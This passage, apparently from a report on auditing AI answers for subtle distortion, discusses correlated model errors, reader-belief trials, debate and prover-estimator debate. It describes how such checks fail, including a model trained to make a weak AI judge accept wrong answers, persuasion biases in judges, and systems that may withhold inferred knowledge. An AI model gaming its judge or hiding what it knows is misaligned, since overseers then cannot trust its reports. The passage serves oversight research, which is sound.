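*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured that correlation by comparing 15 models in pairs as they judged the same claims. Probes that read the models' internal activity were more accurate than the models' written answers, but the probes' errors were at least as strongly correlated, at 0.28.

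Models' errors can be much more similar in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If three equally good forecasters have errors this similar, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, which the paper gives as typical of human forecasters, the reduction would be about 32%. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from other research, and some of the similarity between the models may come from surprising events that no forecaster could have predicted.

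Better models may make this problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same underlying design also make more similar errors. An auditor should therefore avoid a checker from the same family as the system it will check, but using another company's model does not guarantee that its errors will be independent.

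Shared training data can defeat the check. If medical journals published a drug's eight successful trials but not its 12 failed ones, two systems trained on those journals may both conclude that the drug works. Each could honestly report having no important evidence against the drug. Their agreement would add almost no evidence beyond either answer alone. Scientist AI's Guardrail is an extreme case because it relies on the predictor whose answers it checks.

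The auditor needs evidence from another source. A register that lists trials before they start would show that 20 took place, and a new trial would test the conclusion directly. Calibration audits help because they use outcomes from the world rather than from another model.

A checker can also be biased by where it believes an answer came from. Betley and colleagues asked AI coding agents to grade responses labelled with the names of different models, although a single model had written them all. The agents gave higher grades to responses labelled as coming from more capable models. Removing the labels before grading is an easy precaution.

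### Measuring what readers come to believe

A reader-belief trial directly measures how much an answer misleads people. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to read either the AI system's answer or the full evidence, then compares what the two groups believe.

One such trial could use 30 real drugs. For each drug, the experimenters would compile every trial report they could find into a file short enough to read in an hour. They would ask an AI system an ordinary question about the drug, with no instruction to persuade. They would also ask specialists to write a balanced summary of the same length. Each participant would read one of the three texts and state the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the drug works. The results for one drug might be:

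| What participants read | Average belief that the drug works |
|---|---|
| The AI system's answer | 61% |
| The specialists' summary | 54% |
| The full file | 52% |

People who read the AI system's answer end up 9 points above those who read the full file. A fair summary of the same length leaves readers 2 points above, so brevity does not explain the other 7. About 200 readers in each group would usually be enough to detect a 7-point difference, if beliefs vary about as much as in the earlier calculation for a 2-point shift. If the gaps favoured the drug in 25 of the 30 cases, the system would have a consistent bias.

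The experimenters should also ask readers whether the drug would help a woman of seventy. If every trial was on men under forty, readers of the file would probably be cautious, but readers of an answer that overgeneralised would not. This question detects overgeneralisation even if everyone agrees about the drug's effect on young men.

Several experiments contain parts of this design. Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned people to a biased writing assistant or to no assistance, and Danry and colleagues measured beliefs before and after AI explanations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems argued for true and false claims. When people were unsure of their original answer, arguments for false claims were as persuasive as arguments for true ones. Arguments for false claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of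 the truth, but 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

None of these three experiments compared an ordinary AI answer with the full evidence. That comparison takes a lot of work, because it requires a complete file and people willing to read it carefully. Experimenters who make it should check the file readers' estimates against a statistical analysis. They should also look beyond the averages, because an answer that made half its readers 10 points too confident and the other half 10 points too doubtful would seem harmless on average. Even then, the comparison can't reveal a fact that is missing from the file.

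### Debate between two systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater has a reason to point out what the other omits. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided some of the best early evidence for the method. The debaters could read and quote a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers and the debate. Software marked which quotations were genuine.

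| What the judge received | AI judges' accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One AI adviser, assigned the right answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

AI judges that could read the whole story were right about 92% of the time, so debate closed most of the gap. The experiment is also a partial version of the reader-belief trial, although it measured which of two answers the judges chose rather than how strongly they believed it. Making a lone adviser more persuasive reduced the judges' accuracy, but making both debaters more persuasive increased it.

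Later results are less consistent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, using questions chosen so that about half of the judges would start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

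Presentation can also influence the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit first impressions. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only debates in which the changes had also influenced at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates.

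Debate can also be used to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The researchers had to limit the length of the criticisms because the judge favoured long arguments. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time.

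Training Scientist AI's predictor through debate would conflict with its design, because the judge's reaction would become part of the training. LawZero could still use debate to check the predictor's answers after training. The debaters would be separate systems, so they could have goals without giving any to the predictor.

Debate suits questions with a right and a wrong answer. It is less suited to detecting that a stated 72% should have been 70%, because both debaters could make a good case and no single fact would settle it. An auditor could ask a more useful question, such as whether an answer omits evidence that would change a doctor's decision. The opponent would then win by producing the missing trials. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a less adversarial version, in which the systems work together to break their disagreement into simpler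 points that a weak judge can check.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A debater can sometimes win with an argument that everyone knows is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to explain how. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two different, very large primes. It has exactly one divisor between 2 and its square root. Alice splits this range into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a divisor, so one of her ten claims is false.

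Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal the divisor, and there is no known practical way to find it. If the rules require him to choose one part to challenge, he has a one in ten chance of choosing the right one. If Alice then splits that part into ten and he has to choose again, his chance of choosing correctly both times is one in a hundred. Alice will usually win, although both of them know she is wrong.

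Similar arguments could arise outside mathematics. For example, an AI system might support a claim about a drug by giving hundreds of plausible steps, one of which is wrong. This problem has come up in earlier experiments with debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to let Bob assign probabilities instead of choosing a claim to attack. He knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. He can also say there is no chance that all ten are true. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right, and the gain depends on the size of his error. She can't locate the false claim either, so she will probably pick a true one, on which Bob is only 10 points too low, and the false argument no longer helps her much.

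They prove that, on average, an honest Bob can prevent a dishonest Alice from benefiting from such arguments, using not much more computation than she does. However, the bound on his computation grows by a factor of more than 30,000 when the number of claims in each round rises from five to ten, so each round must contain only a few.

An honest Alice can win if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts cannot overturn the conclusion. For a stability value ρ, if each supporting claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then:

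P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. For this argument, ρ is 4, so if each study's result has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most 4 × 5%, or 20%. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, its ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could overturn it.

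If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the method rejects the claim, so it withholds a true answer rather than endorsing a false one. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability. The result applies to idealised debaters and relies on human judgement to settle the final, simplest claims, so a mistake that people consistently make about those claims would go undetected.

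### Combining the checks

The table below compares the checks on the five forms of subtle distortion. The entries for calibration and consistency follow mostly from how those checks work. The entries for omission and debate are less certain because the experiments mostly used plain errors.

| Check | Slight miscalibration | Selection among true facts | Framing | Over-generalisation | Withheld knowledge |
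|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration audit | Yes, with enough outcomes | No | No | If someone tests the broader claim | If the auditor sorts by the unused evidence |
| Changing who benefits | If it depends on who benefits | If it depends on who benefits | If it depends on who benefits | If it depends on who benefits | If it depends on who benefits |
| Consistency checks | Only if the answers conflict | No | If rewording changes the probability | If broad and narrow claims conflict | If related answers imply more |
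| Asking for omitted evidence | No | If the system can supply it | Sometimes | If the system states the limits | Sometimes |
| Independent second explanation | If its errors differ | If it has the missing facts | If it presents them differently | If it states the limits | If it reaches the conclusion itself |
| Reader-belief trial | In a large trial | If the file has the missing facts | Yes | If the questions cover other groups | If readers can infer it from the file |
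| Debate | Rarely | If the opponent finds the missing facts | Unreliably | If the opponent states the limits | If the opponent knows it |

Detecting miscalibration on questions that take decades to settle requires at least two checks, such as a consistency check and a calibration audit. Suppose a system gives a drug a 14% chance of causing kidney failure within 20 years. It also gives a 20% chance that a patient's blood test will be abnormal after one year, and puts the risk of kidney failure at 50% for patients with an abnormal test and 5% for the rest. These answers pass the consistency check, because 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. A year later, the calibration audit finds that 30% of the tests are abnormal. Replacing 20% with 30% in the equation gives a long-term risk of 18.5%, so the system's 14% was too low unless the 50% or 5% figure was also wrong.

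When an answer may mislead through selection or framing, a second system or a follow-up question can suggest what is missing, but only a reader-belief trial can measure how much the omission affects what readers believe. Running the trial on every answer would be far too expensive. An auditor could use the cheaper checks to choose a few hundred suspicious answers, add some random ones to estimate how often those checks miss a problem, and test them all on readers.

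Withheld knowledge is the hardest to detect from answers alone. If a system answers "unknown" when asked whether a drug damages the kidneys, the auditor can ask about blood tests, hospital admissions and deaths, then work out what those answers imply. If the system answers "unknown" to those questions too, it may have nothing to report, or it may have inferred the damage without reporting it. To tell which, the auditor would need a different system that had found the damage, or a way to read the first system's internal activity.
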